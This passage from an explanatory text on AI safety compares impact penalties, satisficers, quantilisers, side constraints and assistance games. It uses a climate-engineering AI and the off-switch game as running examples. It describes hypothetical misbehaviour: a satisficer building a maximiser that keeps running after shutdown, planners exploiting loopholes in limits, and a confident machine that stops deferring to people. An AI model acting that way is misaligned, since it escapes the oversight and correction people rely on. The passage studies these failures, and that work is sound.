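| Harmful plan | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.02 | −0.05 |

No value of λ makes the agent choose the careful plan. It chooses the harmful plan when λ is below about 1.43 and does nothing when λ is higher. The agent can choose the careful plan only if that plan yields more reward per unit of penalty than the harmful one, and here it yields 1.33 compared with 1.43. If ruining the fishery added 0.3 to the penalty instead of 0.1, any λ between 0.67 and 1.33 would work. As the intended change gets larger, the harm accounts for a smaller share of the penalty, and a λ that works is harder to find.

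Designers could exempt the intended change from the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein look for such loopholes because a strict low-impact rule would also forbid an AI to deflect an asteroid headed for Earth. In the example, removing the 0.6 from both plans would make the agent choose the careful one whenever λ exceeded 2. But cooling the planet also changes rain, harvests and sea ice. The designers would have to specify which of these changes count as intended, and they could easily forget one.

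The penalty also has to distinguish good changes from bad ones. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller earns points for production and loses them for each kilogram of waste. The controller may choose a reaction that gives off a little poison over one that gives off a lot of harmless oxygen. They add that an agent that finds a free way to store carbon dioxide while doing another job should use it, but an impact penalty would discourage this.

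Armstrong and Levinstein require the task reward to have a ceiling, because an agent could otherwise accept a huge penalty in exchange for an even larger reward.

### Stopping at good enough

A *satisficer* accepts any plan that is good enough. Bostrom's agent with 32 paperclips is different because, although its target is finite, it still maximises its chance of having met that target. A satisficing grid planner with a target of 99.9 per cent reliability would have no reason to improve on a plan that met the target.

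The weakness is that "good enough" doesn't determine which acceptable plan the agent will choose. One such plan is to build a maximiser and let it do the work, which might be the easiest option for an agent that programs well. Switching off the satisficer may then come too late to stop the maximiser. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) warn in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that the agents an AI creates to help it may keep running after people shut down the original.

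Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more precise alternative, the *quantiliser*. It starts from a base distribution of plans, such as those human engineers might write, and ranks the plans by expected score. A q-quantiliser then picks at random from the top fraction q. With 1,000 equally likely plans and q at 0.1, it picks one of the best 100.

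Suppose that one of the 1,000 plans would poison a river, and that it also has the highest score because the objective leaves rivers out. A maximiser would certainly choose it, but the quantiliser would do so only one time in 100. In general, no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so if costs are never negative,

expected cost of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution.

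MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a 0.1-quantiliser causes, on average, at most 10 times as much harm as following the base distribution would, and a 0.01-quantiliser at most 100 times. The bound holds even for harms that nobody thought to include in the objective. MIRI also uses it to answer the objection that a quantiliser might build a maximiser. If human engineers would hardly ever do that, a quantiliser is unlikely to either. This answer is weaker now than it was in 2015, because engineers hand work to AI agents every day.

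*When to use quantilization* justifies the approach by arguing that people may forget to mention some failures in the objective, but ought not to forget the mistakes they often make themselves. This is doubtful for ecological harm, because people often drain wetlands on purpose. If 50 of the 1,000 plans drained a wetland and all 50 scored well, the quantiliser would choose one of them half the time.

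Repetition also weakens the protection. If the quantiliser makes 100 separate decisions, each with a 1 per cent chance of poisoning a river, the chance that it poisons at least one is 63 per cent. With 100 of the engineers' own plans, each with a risk of one in 1,000, the chance would be about 10 per cent. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games, and also when common actions have extremely good or bad results.

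Making a quantiliser more capable also weakens its safety guarantee. To find a plan that only one engineer in a billion would think of, q has to be about a billionth, and the bound then allows a billion times the normal expected harm. Quantilisers therefore suit tasks that people can nearly do themselves, like dispatching power stations, better than re-engineering the climate, which is much further from anything people have done.

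*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a related bound for any system that stays close to a trusted one. Let M be the width of the range of possible errors in the proxy, and let d measure how differently the two systems behave. The average error can then change by at most

M √(d/2).

With M at 100 points and d at 0.02, the change is at most 10 points. The paper notes that this bound doesn't guarantee better performance and can be loose. For a 0.1-quantiliser, d can be as high as 2.3, and the formula gives 107 points, more than the whole range of errors.

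### Limits the agent may not cross

A *side constraint* is a fixed rule that every plan has to satisfy, such as a minimum river flow. A penalty would let the agent cross the limit in return for a large enough gain elsewhere. A side constraint rules this out, which is an advantage against a maximiser because its gains may be enormous.

In the earlier example of a planner with 100 units of land and water, suppose the designers require at least 30 units for food and 25 for the river. The planner takes the remaining 45 for emission cuts. The true value is 10.43, close to the best possible 10.52. If the designers forget the river, the planner leaves 30 units for food, takes the other 70 and drains the river. Constraints must therefore cover every necessity, just as objectives must.

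The planner leaves exactly 30 units for food, because each unit above the minimum would lower its score. A human manager might keep some in reserve for a bad year, but the planner has no reason to unless the rule requires it. If the scientists set the minimum slightly too low, there is no reserve to cover the shortfall.

Goodhart's law makes this worse. The planner will tend to choose plans whose river flow it has overestimated, so it will break the limit more often than one would expect from its average accuracy.

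The wording of a limit also matters. A rule that a grid must meet 99.99 per cent of yearly demand allows only 53 minutes without power a year if everyone shares the cuts equally. But it also allows the controller to leave a town that uses 1 per cent of the electricity without power for more than three and a half days. If supplying that town is expensive, a controller designed to minimise cost may do this.

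Earth scientists have proposed nine *planetary boundaries* that could serve as limits for an AI with a climate goal. They cover such things as fresh water, ocean acidity and nitrogen pollution, and human societies should be reasonably safe within them. These boundaries could help with the problem of forgotten variables, but people had already crossed seven of the nine by 2025. An agent strictly required to respect them all would therefore start with no permissible plan. Designers could instead require steady progress back towards each boundary.

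An optimiser could exploit the boundary for aerosols. This boundary limits the difference in aerosols between the northern and southern hemispheres, because such a difference shifts the monsoon rains. An agent that injected equal amounts into both hemispheres to cool the planet would not change this number, however much it injected. The measure is sensible for pollution from factories and fires, but nobody designed it to limit deliberate cooling.

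Fixed rules can also be too rigid. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent with a rule against irreversible changes could never make an omelette, because that requires breaking eggs. The same rule would bar an AI with a climate goal from most construction. Even well-chosen limits don't guarantee that a trained agent will behave well, as the RL2Grid tests showed when the constrained agents failed.

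### Leaving the agent unsure of the objective

Russell's remedy is to stop giving machines fixed objectives. A machine's only aim would be to satisfy human preferences, and it would start out uncertain what they are and learn about them from what people do. The mathematical version is an *assistance game*, in which a person and a machine receive the same payoff but only the person knows what it depends on. The request for 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide is then one piece of evidence about what people want, along with the facts that they eat fish and live near coasts.

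A machine that can go on learning its objective would not need to start with the huge amount of information that Marklund and colleagues say a fixed objective must contain. This approach also helps explain why impact penalties work. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes a game in which the agent learns its true objective only later. Until then, it does best by staying able to achieve many plausible objectives, which is roughly what attainable utility preservation rewards. Turner does not claim to have found a reliable way to stop AI agents from seeking power.

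In 2017, Russell and several colleagues used a model called the off-switch game to show that uncertainty can give a machine a reason to let people stop it. Suppose a plan is worth 10 to people if it is good, −50 if it is bad, and 0 if it is blocked. The machine can carry out the plan at once or ask a person, who approves good plans and blocks bad ones.

| Machine's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking someone who never errs | Asking is better if the person errs less than |
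|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.0 | 9.0 | 36% of the time |
| 99% | 9.4 | 9.9 | 4.8% |
| 99.9% | 9.94 | 9.99 | 0.5% |

The machine asks because the person may know something it doesn't. As the machine becomes more confident, the person must be more reliable for asking to be worthwhile, and a machine that was completely certain would gain nothing by asking. Delays also make asking less worthwhile.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has objected that a machine would stop deferring to people once it had learned all it could about their preferences. That would be fine if it had learned them correctly, but dangerous if it were confident and wrong. Suppose its designers let it consider only two possibilities, that people care about temperature alone or about temperature and rain. The machine could learn a great deal about rain and never consider the acidity of the ocean. Acidity would then be missing from the list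 of possible objectives instead of from the objective itself.

Human behaviour is also ambiguous evidence of what people want. People who buy cheap fish may want a healthy fishery, or they may not have thought about it. Different people want different things, so the game needs some rule for weighing the preferences of a farmer in the Sahel against those of a homeowner in Miami. A capable system might also influence the preferences it is supposed to learn. Russell has warned that recommendation algorithms already do this, by making users' tastes more extreme and so easier to predict.

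Nobody has yet shown how to train a large language model to be reliably uncertain in this way, though developers can train models to ask questions. Examples of mistakes may not be enough to teach them to ask. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), training that included examples of wrong actions did not lead any version of the agent to ask which contact a user meant when the request was ambiguous. The paper cites earlier work in which agents learned to ask by training on example dialogues in which someone requests clarification.

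Lindner and colleagues suggest that a high impact penalty could prompt the agent to consult its designers instead of only lowering its score. This might suit climate goals better than an ordinary penalty, because people could approve the large changes they wanted. They would also see fewer trivial requests. If one in 100 risky decisions prompted a question, a project with 10,000 such decisions would produce 100 questions, few enough for people to study each one.
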